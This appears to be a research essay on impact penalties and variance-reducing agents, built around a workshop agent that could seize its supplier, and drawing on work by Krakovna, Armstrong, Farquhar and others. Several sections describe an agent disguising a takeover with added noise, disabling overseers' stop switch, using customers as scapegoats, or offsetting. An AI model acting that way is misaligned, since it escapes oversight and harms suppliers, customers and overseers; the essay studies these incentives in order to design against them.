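Only the source penalty distinguishes avoidance from suppression. To see how the other two affect an agent's choices, suppose the agent minimises its outcome variance plus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight the designer sets.

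With the shortfall penalty, a plan whose variance v is 9 or less scores v + λ(9 − v). If λ is below 1, the agent prefers the takeover plan because it has the lowest variance. If λ is above 1, the agent prefers to leave the variance at 9 and follows the fixed plan. If λ is exactly 1, all these plans tie. No weight makes the agent prefer the low-exposure plan, because the penalty either cancels the preference for low variance or doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn of a similar problem with penalties in general. A designer who starts with a very heavy penalty and slowly reduces it might go straight from an agent that does nothing to a dangerous one.

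The tracking penalty limits how much the agent steadies the total, regardless of how it does so. The low-exposure and compensating plans score 1 + 4λ, the takeover plan 9λ and the fixed plan 9, so for any λ between 0.2 and 2 the agent picks one of the harmless plans. But an agent that partly seizes the supplier and shrinks the shock to a third of its original size also yields 15 + U/3, so it gets the same score as the harmless plans.

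The source penalty is 4 for the partial seizure and zero for the low-exposure plan, but a small incentive to interfere remains. If the agent follows the low-exposure plan and also reduces the supplier shock by a tenth, the variance falls from 1 to 0.81, while the penalty is 9 × 0.1² = 0.09. With λ at 1, the sum is 0.90, so the agent does better by slightly reducing the shock. Raising λ to 10 shrinks the best reduction to about 1% but doesn't eliminate it, because squaring makes the penalty on small changes tiny. If the designer penalizes the root of the mean squared change instead, a weight of 2/3 or more removes this incentive.

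### A disguised takeover

An agent can also control the supplier without making the total steadier. Suppose it seizes the supplier, holds the shock at 0, and adds random noise N to the workshop's output, where N is independent of U and has mean 0 and variance 9. The total is then 15 + N, which has the same variance as the baseline, so the shortfall penalty is 0. The tracking penalty is the variance of N − U, which is 18, and the source penalty is 9, as it is for the open takeover.

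A preference for low variance gives the agent no reason to choose the disguised takeover, since the fixed plan has the same variance and is less trouble. The agent would need some other benefit from controlling the supplier, such as cheaper parts. If the shortfall penalty is heavy enough to prevent an open takeover, the disguised takeover and the fixed plan score the same, so even a slight benefit of that kind would lead the agent to choose the disguised takeover.

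The tracking penalty is twice as high for the disguised takeover as for the open one, although the supplier fares the same in both cases. A coin toss that affects nobody outside the workshop gets the same penalty as an open takeover. Both results follow from comparing totals that combine what happens at the supplier and in the workshop.

Fund managers know the tracking penalty as tracking error. *Tracking error ex ante versus ex post measures* notes that practitioners usually define it as the variance, or standard deviation, of the difference between a portfolio's returns and those of a benchmark such as a stock index. In 1992 the economist Richard Roll identified a problem with judging managers by tracking error. A manager who considers only returns relative to the benchmark neglects the portfolio's total risk.

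The workshop has the same problem. If the agent picks a product that depends more heavily on the supplier and yields 15 + 5U/3, the total differs from the baseline by 2U/3. The tracking penalty is therefore 4, the same as for the low-exposure plan, even though the variance is 25 instead of that plan's 1. An agent that minimised only tracking error would follow the fixed plan and so keep all of the baseline's variance.

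### Choosing the baseline

These calculations take the baseline as known. Research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes to its surroundings during a task, shows how much depends on choosing it well. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave their agents this reward at each step:

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

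Here r is the reward for the task, d measures the deviation from the baseline, and β is the weight. They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing all along.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, adapted from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

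In a grid world called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

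In another grid world, called Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting, where an agent undoes the effects of its own actions to get closer to the baseline.

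Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several ways of measuring deviation. Unreachability is how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss, over all states s, in how easily the agent can reach them:

d = average over s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already at s, 0 if it can never get there from x, and usually between 0 and 1 if it needs several steps. Attainable utility replaces these states with a set of other goals and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve them has changed. The table shows which combinations avoided the bad behaviour.

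| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Only unreachability avoided interference | All variants avoided offsetting |
| Inaction | All variants avoided interference | Two of eight variants avoided offsetting, and one did so sometimes |
| Stepwise inaction | All variants avoided interference | All variants avoided offsetting |

Unreachability passed the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect what the agent did. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, while the agents that interfered or offset scored 0, so a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than none. The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what inaction would lead to and chose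 the β that worked best in each case, judged by a measure of the designer's true preferences that the agents never saw.

### Applying these results to variance

The same reasoning applies to variance, which Krakovna and colleagues did not study. Suppose the supplier is modernising its warehouse, which will reduce the variance of its deliveries from 9 to 4 even if the agent does nothing. If the designer uses the starting variance of 9 as the baseline, an agent on the fixed plan gets a shortfall penalty of 5 because the supplier improved. With λ above 1, the agent would gain by obstructing the modernisation. An inaction baseline avoids this because it already includes the modernisation.

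Offsetting can happen here too, if the agent collects its reward when the customer receives the order and the tracking penalty compares totals at the end of the day. Suppose a bad delivery would have cut production to 12 widgets, but the agent compensates and makes 14. Once the customer has the order, the agent can take back 2 widgets and scrap them. After a good delivery, it can make 2 extra that nobody ordered. The day's total then matches the baseline, so the tracking penalty is 0, but the customer has lost the benefit.

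The stepwise baseline removes that incentive and creates another. Suppose the agent seizes the supplier for good on the first of 100 days and wants the sum of the daily variances to be low. From the second day on, doing nothing would leave the supplier under its control, so the baseline includes the seizure. The agent incurs a source penalty of 9λ once and lowers the variance by 9 every day, or 900 in total. The penalty deters it only if λ is above 100.

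Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow if the agent did nothing further. One rollout starts after the agent's latest action and the other starts from the baseline. In the workshop, adding up the predicted change over all 100 days would raise the penalty for the seizure to 900λ on the first day, so the seizure would not be worthwhile for any λ above 1.

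However, rollouts don't give the agent a reason to undo what it has set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent driving along a straight road with a red light ahead. When it accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit a pedestrian at the light, and the agent gets the penalty at once. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is what happens by default, so it gains nothing by braking. Similarly, an agent that seized the supplier for one urgent order would have no reason to give it back.

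So some offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes between effects that result from completing the task and effects that are only steps towards it. The agent should offset only the second kind. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, but an agent that rescues a vase should not put it back on the belt. In the workshop, the agent should return a van it borrowed from the supplier but let the customer keep the widgets.

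Vika would use the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and rely on the task reward to protect the results that matter. In the Vase world, the agent would get a reward for every step in which the vase is intact, not just for taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm elsewhere, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They add that many tasks have no clear point of completion. A workshop with a standing order for 15 widgets a day is one example.

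In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a middle course in which the agent compares a whole plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent would then clean up after itself in the short term but leave old changes alone, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. If an agent signed a supply contract ten years ago and the supplier has since hired staff to fulfil it, the agent should not cancel the contract to restore the original variance.

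The measure of deviation can cause another problem. Krakovna and colleagues also used a grid world from the existing AI Safety Gridworlds test set, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, the box can never be moved out again. Every push is irreversible, so the unreachability penalty was at its maximum whichever way the box was pushed, and agents with that penalty took the shorter route and left the box in the corner. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties increase with the damage, and agents with those penalties chose the safer push. For the same reason, a source penalty that only recorded whether the supplier's process had changed would be a poor choice, because an agent that had already asked for a firmer delivery date would receive no further penalty for a full seizure.

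### When doing nothing is not a safe default

A baseline of inaction can be dangerous. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too. Lindner and colleagues note that the inaction baseline fails in the same way if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

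In the two-shift workshop, the first shift makes 7 + U widgets and the second makes 8. If the agent runs the second shift and its baseline is literal inaction, the baseline total is only 7 + U. The designer avoids this by naming the existing routine as the default. But after a few years, the people who knew that routine may have left, and the baseline would then describe a workshop that nobody could restore.

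Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline in which the AI is never switched on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They acknowledge that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. The owner of the workshop would do much the same, so a realistic prediction of the workshop without this agent might include another agent in its place.

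The baseline also determines how the agent treats its overseers. Suppose again that they may stop the workshop with probability 0.1, and that they would never have stopped the existing routine. On the fixed plan, the actual total then differs from the baseline by −(15 + U) on a tenth of days and by nothing on the rest. The tracking penalty is

0.1 × (225 + 9) − 1.5² = 21.15

If the agent disables the stop switch, the total always matches the baseline and the tracking penalty is 0. The penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to disable the switch that a plain preference for low variance already creates. If the overseers would have stopped the old routine on the same days, the penalties are reversed, with 0 for leaving the switch alone and 21.15 for disabling it. The source penalty is 0 either way, because it covers only the supplier. To protect the overseers, the designer would have to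 list their decisions as a second source.

Krakovna and colleagues saw related behaviour in a world where the agent can disable an off switch that would stop it before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty on relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses. They left the switch alone if the penalty also counted gains, though Krakovna and colleagues caution that such a penalty may hinder useful changes more. The shortfall penalty also counts changes in only one direction. If the overseers would never have stopped the old routine, the penalty is 0 whether or not the workshop agent disables the switch.

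### Other people's reactions

People respond to what an agent does, and a designer has to decide whether the agent is responsible for their responses. Suppose the supplier notices that the compensating plan lets its customer cope with anything, and becomes careless. The shock grows from U to 4U/3, a mean squared change of 1. The agent did not act on the supplier directly, but the shock would not have grown without the agent.

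If the source penalty includes such reactions, the agent has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by hiding how well it copes. Researchers who study side effects call an agent "clingy" when it tries to stop other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. Arbital gives an extreme case, in which an AI alters its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had not acted.

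If the penalty leaves out other people's reactions, the agent can use those people as scapegoats. For example, it could persuade the customer to buy the supplier and impose a rigid schedule. The shock would disappear and the total would be as steady as under the takeover plan, but the agent would incur no penalty because the customer made the decision.

Both problems come from the same choice, so reducing one tends to make the other worse. A penalty that distinguished honest advice from manipulation would help, but nothing in the baseline's mathematics makes this distinction. Threatening the customer and giving them a good argument can change the deliveries by the same amount. It is unclear how far clinginess would go in practice. Controlling people closely enough to stop them reacting is itself a large effect, so a penalty that counts effects on people might discourage it.

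### Chaos

The tracking and source penalties both compare what happens with what would have happened on the same day without the agent. This is a problem in a chaotic world, where tiny causes grow into large differences. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The outcome is important, but Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it shouldn't count as a high impact, because any number of trivial events could have decided such an election.

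Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent with a strong penalty of this kind would do nothing in a chaotic environment. If the designer weakened the penalty enough for the agent to act, the penalty might no longer prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, because they foresee more of the differences they will make.

In the workshop, chaos can have effects besides discouraging action. Suppose every plan involves emails and orders that slightly change the times at which lorries leave the supplier, and traffic then changes which days have bad deliveries. The new shock has the same distribution as U but is independent of it, except under the takeover plan, where the shock is still 0.

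| Plan | Tracking penalty with reshuffled deliveries | Source penalty with reshuffled deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan | 27 | 18 |
| Fixed plan | 18 | 18 |
| Low-exposure plan | 10 | 18 |
| Compensating plan | 10 | 18 |
| Takeover plan | 9 | 9 |

The difference between two independent shocks, each with variance 9, has variance 18, whereas the difference between a shock of 0 and U has variance only 9. The takeover plan now has the lowest penalty of either kind, so the source penalty favors what it should prevent. The shortfall penalty is the same as before because it compares variances, not particular days.

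A powerful agent could lower these penalties further by forcing every delivery to be exactly what it would have been. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in a comment on Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that an AI with a large impact penalty would use technology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and push the world back onto its old path.

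Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the penalty should depend on what the AI can predict. Changing one small event hardly changes the probability of a hurricane as long as many of its other causes remain uncertain, so the AI would see no difference to correct. Yudkowsky and others answered that some side effects are predictable. For instance, an AI might foresee that its answer to a question would lead a researcher to break up with a partner, and then go to extraordinary lengths to reunite them. Christiano's reply therefore works only for accidents that nobody could foresee.

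### Comparing distributions

Christiano's point suggests returning to the distribution test and comparing the distribution of deliveries with its baseline instead of comparing them day by day. One way is to pair old and new shocks so that the mean squared change is as small as possible. If both distributions have the same mean and shape, this minimum is the squared difference between their standard deviations, which is (3 − 3)² = 0 for reshuffled deliveries and (0 − 3)² = 9 for the takeover plan. The source penalty then returns to its original values, 0 for the harmless plans and 9 for the takeover. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities instead of single histories, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did this in practice.

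The drawback is that an agent can substitute one source of chance for another. Comparing the distributions of totals does not detect the disguised takeover, because 15 + N can be distributed exactly like 15 + U. Comparing the distributions of deliveries does detect it, but not the agent that seizes a supplier and sets its deliveries from a list of random numbers. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI might reorganise the world to suit its goal and still produce a future whose distribution has the same general shape as the baseline's.

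Armstrong and Levinstein also propose describing the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. For the workshop, the designer could add the supplier's wages, working hours and deliveries to other customers. An agent that took control would have to keep all of these looking normal. They accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it chose, so the method has to stop the AI before that point.

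Another of Armstrong's ideas from *The mathematics of reduced impact* fits the supplier better. If an AI has little impact, the same facts should matter for predicting the future whether or not anyone builds it. For example, the name of the next president normally matters more than some obscure weakness of the human mind, but if an AI plans to exploit that weakness to seize power, the weakness matters more.

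Armstrong didn't apply this idea to variance, but it would detect the random list. W is again the background conditions, such as weather and staffing, that make deliveries better or worse. Under the existing routine, U equals W, so their correlation is 1. If the agent sets deliveries from its own list, the correlation falls to 0, even though deliveries vary as much as before. If chaos only changes which days are bad, W changes along with U and the correlation is still 1.

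The designer would still need to compare variances, because a partial seizure that shrinks every shock to a third leaves the correlation at 1. With both comparisons, the penalty would catch the open takeover, the partial seizure, the disguised takeover and the random list. Unless the designer made an exception, it would also apply to suppression that people want, such as a supplier's free promise to deliver on time. It would still miss an agent that only spies on the supplier.

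## Counting only the variance that comes from the agent's own conduct

A penalty for suppression works only if it outweighs what the agent gains from suppression, and the right weight is hard to find. A designer could instead remove that gain by measuring variance in a way that gives the agent no credit for changing its surroundings. The easiest way is to ignore the surroundings. A more ambitious way is to estimate how much the total would vary if the agent followed its plan while the supplier behaved as it would have anyway.

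### Squared deviation of aspiration

The cheap way is SatisfIA's short-sighted criterion, which favours actions that keep the expected total close to the current target. Write A(s) for the target in state s, A(s, a) for the expected total that the agent would aim for after action a, and V_min(s) and V_max(s) for the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach. The squared deviation of aspiration, or SDA, is

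SDA(s, a) = (A(s, a) − A(s))² / (V_max(s) − V_min(s))²

The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. For tasks that cover several quantities, Dima and colleagues suggest using the Hausdorff distance to compare the sets of acceptable totals before and after the action. This is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

In the two-shift workshop, the agent can reach expected totals from 7 to 23, so making 3 more or 3 fewer widgets scores 3²/16², or about 0.035. The other four plans leave the expected total at 15 and score 0. The compensating plan's score of 0 assumes that the agent revises its second-shift target when it sees the delivery, to 10 widgets after a bad delivery and 6 after a good one. If the target stays at 8, as under the rule Dima and colleagues propose, making 10 or 6 counts as a deviation of 2.

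SDA therefore doesn't reward the takeover, but, unlike outcome variance, it gives the agent no reason to prefer the low-exposure plan to the fixed plan. Averaging the numerator of SDA over the agent's random choices gives the agent's share of the variance in the step-by-step split.

SatisfIA illustrates how much freedom this leaves through the example of an agent that has a week to come home with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. In the first days, the agent can harvest or eat any number up to that limit and still reach 14, so every action scores 0. If it wastes those days, it may have to harvest exactly six apples a day at the end. Few actions may then match the target, and an agent that strictly minimised SDA would have no freedom left to apply safety criteria.

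SatisfIA therefore recommends a softer use of SDA, in which the agent considers each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β · SDA). With β = 20, the agent would consider "3 more" about half as often as an action with an SDA of 0.

### Holding the supplier at its baseline

The second measure uses the causal model of the workshop, where the shock is U = h(a, W), the agent's adjustment is R = r(a, U, C) and the total is Y = g(a, U) + R. Let ā stand for the existing routine. We first work out the shock that the routine would have produced, U₀ = h(ā, W). We then put U₀ in place of U in the other two equations, while the agent's plan a stays in force, and compute the variance of the result:

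held-fixed variance of a = Var[ g(a, U₀) + r(a, U₀, C) ]

The agent can still react to deliveries in this calculation, but it reacts to the ones that an undisturbed supplier would have sent.

| Plan | Total with the supplier at baseline | Held-fixed variance | Outcome variance | Numerator of SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan | 15 + C + U | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Fixed plan | 15 + U | 9 | 9 | 0 |
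| Low-exposure plan | 15 + U/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compensating plan | 15 + U − 2U/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takeover plan | 15 + U | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The low-exposure and compensating plans still get full credit. The takeover plan scores the same as the fixed plan, because its schedule would yield 15 + U if the supplier were still free.

The measure also handles several cases in which the baseline penalties failed. An agent that partly seizes the supplier and reduces the shock to a third of its size still scores 9. An agent that seizes the supplier, sets its deliveries from a list of random numbers and adjusts production to match scores 18, because its adjustments would be useless against real deliveries. Persuading the customer to take over the supplier doesn't improve the agent's score either, because the score doesn't depend on who changed the deliveries. If chaos only changes which days are bad, all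 five values stay the same.

### Incentives to control and incentives to respond

The calculation borrows from the theory of incentives in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which is built on causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility and everything else. Arrows show causal influence, and those into the decision show what the agent can observe. For a system that recommends posts, one arrow runs directly from the choice of posts to the user's clicks, and another path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks.

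The theory separates such paths using nested counterfactuals, where one hypothetical sits inside another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. We can ask how students would do in the test if the lecture stayed offline but they attended as if it were online. The answer isolates the effect the decision has through attendance.

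Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the following holds for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d:

E[ utility if X were as d would make it | observations ] ≠ E[ utility | observations ]

Suppose the agent could choose how its decision influences X separately from how it influences everything else. The agent has a control incentive on X if that choice would matter and if its decision can influence X. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but if none of its moves can make the opponent resign, it has no control incentive on the resignation.

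A control incentive on X is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

In the workshop, a path leads from the agent's plan through the deliveries to the total, so an agent that dislikes variance may have a control incentive on the deliveries. Using the held-fixed variance removes the arrow from the plan to the deliveries, which breaks this path.

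Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists if every optimal policy changes its decision when X changes in some way. Similarly, a compensating agent responds to the deliveries, while a suppressing agent controls them. A designer may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to something without an incentive to control it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which an AI should respond to by shutting down.

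However, cutting the arrow into the deliveries removes only the workshop agent's incentive to seize the supplier. The agent still has an incentive to spy on the supplier, because an agent that gains from responding to a variable also gains from observing it sooner or more accurately. If the workshop agent read the supplier's private messages and cancelled every shock completely, its held-fixed variance would be 0.

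### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this analysis into a way of training agents. It divides the state of the world into robust and delicate parts. A variable is delicate if designers can't easily specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent chooses the action a that maximises the reward it would get if the delicate variables developed as they would have under a default action ā, so its choice can't affect the objective through those variables.

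Farquhar and colleagues apply the method to expected reward, so the held-fixed variance is a small extension of their idea. For plans that average 15, a designer can use Armstrong's utility function, −(Y − 15)², as the reward and treat the deliveries as delicate.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it calculates no benefit from pushing and goes the long way.

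If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the same agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push to account for the harm that the agent's own reward leaves out.

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated the users' preferences as delicate but let the system gain from users' loyalty, on the view that a good service may fairly keep its users. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in preferences, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because seeing a topic is enough to change a simulated user's taste.

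The designer also has to decide how the delicate variables would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trusted default policy the most principled basis for this. As rougher substitutes, they suggest using a rule for how the variables usually change or holding the variables at their present values. All three methods reduced the drift by similar amounts.

Freezing the shock would be a mistake when measuring variance, because the agent gets credit for coping with deliveries only if the imagined deliveries still vary. With the shock held at 0, the lottery plan has a variance of 9 and the other four plans have a variance of 0, the same ranking that SDA gives.

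### An incentive removed is not an action forbidden

Scoring an agent by held-fixed variance neither rewards nor penalizes control of the supplier. Suppose the agent switches to a product that is made from one standard part and depends on the supplier only a third as much. The held-fixed variance is then 1. But the agent's huge standing order for the part drives away the supplier's other customers, until the supplier depends entirely on the workshop. The agent gets credit only for its choice of product, but that choice also gives it control of the supplier.

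*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates control incentives to intention. Under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. The workshop agent would then have taken control of the supplier unintentionally, though the effect on the supplier would be the same.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them rarely do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people already face many attempts to influence them. A small supplier with one dominant customer probably isn't, because ordinary changes in that customer's orders could ruin it. Farquhar and colleagues see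 no general way to prove stability.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) think the problem goes beyond accidents. In their example, an AI for a mobile game picks each new player's first opponent and tries to increase spending on equipment. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may overrate it and buy one. To remove the incentive to change the player's opinion of the items, the designer has the AI predict purchases as if that opinion had not changed.

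This works in a simple version of the game. Whichever opponent the AI picks, the player learns that swords are useful, and a player with an unchanged opinion would buy the cheaper of two equally good swords. But a match can also change what the player knows about the game in ways that are correlated with the change of opinion. In the replies, Armstrong warns that an AI can then learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the opinion, although the objective doesn't directly reward that.

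The researchers who made the original proposal agreed that an agent can still influence a variable without having a control incentive on it. They had already added the word "instrumental" to the term to separate control as a means from control as a side effect. A June 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds impact incentives, which cover predictable side effects as well as instrumental control. A designer who checked for impact incentives could notice the standing order, which a check for instrumental control alone would miss.

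A designer could also combine the held-fixed variance with the source penalty. When the agent gains nothing from suppression, even a small penalty makes it prefer an equally steady plan that leaves the supplier alone. The penalty has to be larger if control brings another benefit, such as cheaper parts.

One such benefit is meeting the target. Suppose the supplier declines, the existing routine yields only 12 + U, and the workshop can't make up the difference. If the designer uses the held-fixed measure for the variance but still requires an actual average of 15, the agent may have to seize the supplier to reach it. The designer can prevent this by also holding the supplier at its baseline when computing the mean. The agent then can't meet the target, and has to report that or accept a lower one.

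### Naming what to protect

Choosing which variables the calculation holds fixed is what Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If the designer protects the weather and staffing W instead of the deliveries U, controlling the supplier counts as avoidance, so the takeover plan's held-fixed variance is 0.

The designer can also let the agent get credit for repairing a leaking pipe by leaving the pipe off the list. But the agent gets no credit for negotiating a firmer delivery date with a willing supplier, because the list covers deliveries no matter how the agent changes them. To give credit for that, the designer would have to treat agreed changes separately, which again raises the question of what counts as free consent.

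The result depends on exactly which variable the designer protects. Suppose the overseers would stop the existing routine with probability 0.1, the same as for the agent. If the designer protects the overseers' decision to stop the workshop, an agent on the fixed plan can still disable the switch. The overseers decide as before, but their decision no longer affects the total, so the held-fixed variance falls from 28.35 to 9. In this calculation, disabling the switch counts as avoidance.

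The designer should instead protect whether the workshop actually stops. The held-fixed variance is then 28.35 with or without a working switch. But the agent can lower the variance to 8.1 by shipping 15 widgets from a warehouse whenever the workshop stops. The designer may therefore also need to protect whether the widgets reach the customer.

### Planning as if the agent had no influence

An agent with this objective plans for an imaginary world and then carries out the plan in the real one. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives the example of a recommender that picks five posts to show a user one at a time. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 50% and on a panda post with probability 40%, and leaves if they don't click. Clicking on one panda post makes the user so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts would therefore get 2 clicks on average,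 and five cat posts about 0.97. The agent ignores the change in taste, so it estimates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and shows cat posts.

That loss of clicks is intended, but in other cases the agent might make its own results worse without meaning to. Suppose again that the compensating plan makes the supplier careless, but the shock now grows to 4U. The total is then 15 + 4U/3, which has a variance of 16, compared with 9 under the fixed plan. The agent still expects a variance of 1 because its calculation leaves out the supplier's reaction.

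Replanning each day with up-to-date information helps only partly. The agent would notice that deliveries had worsened and could compensate more strongly. But it would never return to the fixed plan to make the supplier careful again, because that benefit would also come through the deliveries. At least the agent has no reason to hide how well it copes, as it might under a source penalty that counted the supplier's reactions.

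Because it replans, the agent will also use any control it happens to acquire, just as the ice-cream agent takes the short way once the person is in the river. If the supplier came under its control by accident, the agent would take steady deliveries as its starting point when it replanned the next morning, and would have no reason to restore the supplier's independence.

### The need for a trusted causal model

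Nobody can observe the held-fixed variance of the takeover plan, because an agent that controls the supplier never receives the deliveries that a free supplier would have sent. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects within a single time step, experiments alone can't determine path-specific effects of the kind they use. A designer can compute them in a simulation, or estimate them with further assumptions about how the variables depend on one another.

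Everitt, Fox and colleagues report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, so a designer can't avoid this difficulty by collecting more records of behaviour. They add that causal diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is and have trouble with causal relationships that change over time. The workshop agent could cause such a change if it found a new way to influence the supplier after the designer had drawn the diagram.

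Even with a correct diagram, we need data about what would happen without the agent's influence. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that a recommender rarely has data on what its users thought before it began to influence them. It could be trained only on users who have seen one post each, but that would leave much less data and probably make its recommendations worse. The workshop has records from before the agent arrived, though these become less useful as the supplier's staff, machines and other customers change.

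If the agent learns the model from production figures alone, it may confuse a partial seizure of the supplier with a switch to a less exposed product. The model would then give the seizure a held-fixed variance of 1 instead of 9, and the designer would again be rewarding suppression. To avoid this, the model needs separate records of what the supplier sent and what the agent did to obtain it.

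## Limits on how far variance may be reduced

A designer without a reliable causal model of the supplier can still measure ordinary outcome variance and stop rewarding reductions below a chosen limit. For example, the agent's loss could be the amount by which the variance exceeds the limit, and zero otherwise. The table shows which workshop plans meet each of three possible limits, and what happens if the agent picks at random among the plans that meet the limit.

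| Limit on the variance | Plans that meet it | Chance of picking the takeover plan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Fixed, low-exposure, compensating, takeover | 1/4 |
| 1 | Low-exposure, compensating, takeover | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | Takeover | 1 |

With a limit of 9, the agent gains nothing by seizing the supplier, because the fixed plan already meets the limit. With a limit of 1, it has to reduce its exposure or compensate. With a limit of 0.5, it has to take over, unless it can cancel at least 76% of each shock instead of two thirds. The designer therefore needs to know how far harmless methods can lower the variance, which can change. If the variance of the supplier's deliveries rises from 9 to 16, the two harmless plans have a variance of about 1.8, so the agent has to take over to meet a limit of 1.

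The designer also has to account for human overseers when setting the limit. If overseers stop the workshop with probability 0.1, the fixed plan has a variance of 28.35, and 20.25 of that would remain even if the agent cancelled every supplier shock. Disabling the stop switch instead would lower the variance to exactly 9. A limit of 9 therefore gives the agent a reason to escape oversight, although the same limit would be harmless in a workshop without overseers.

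*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, but concedes that an agent whose drive ends at a threshold may never take that disadvantage into account. In the workshop, this concession holds only if the agent can reach the threshold while people remain free to intervene.

A designer might also set a floor, so that the agent incurs a loss if the variance falls too low. A floor of 5 and a limit of 9 rule out the takeover plan, but they also rule out the low-exposure and compensating plans. An agent on the low-exposure plan could meet the floor by tossing a coin to decide between making 2 more widgets and 2 fewer, which raises its variance from 1 to 5. The customer then gets a less reliable order, and the supplier is no better off. If the floor is 10, even an agent on the fixed plan has to add noise. The disguised takeover can satisfy any floor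 and limit, because it replaces the supplier's shock with the agent's own noise.

### Limits within an aspiration

The agents that Dima and colleagues designed can aim for several quantities at once, so a designer could include the limit in the aspiration. The two quantities would be the day's total and its square, and the aspiration would be a mean total of 15 and a mean square of at most 234, which is 15² plus a variance of 9. The state would have to record the running total so that the agent could square it at the end of the day.

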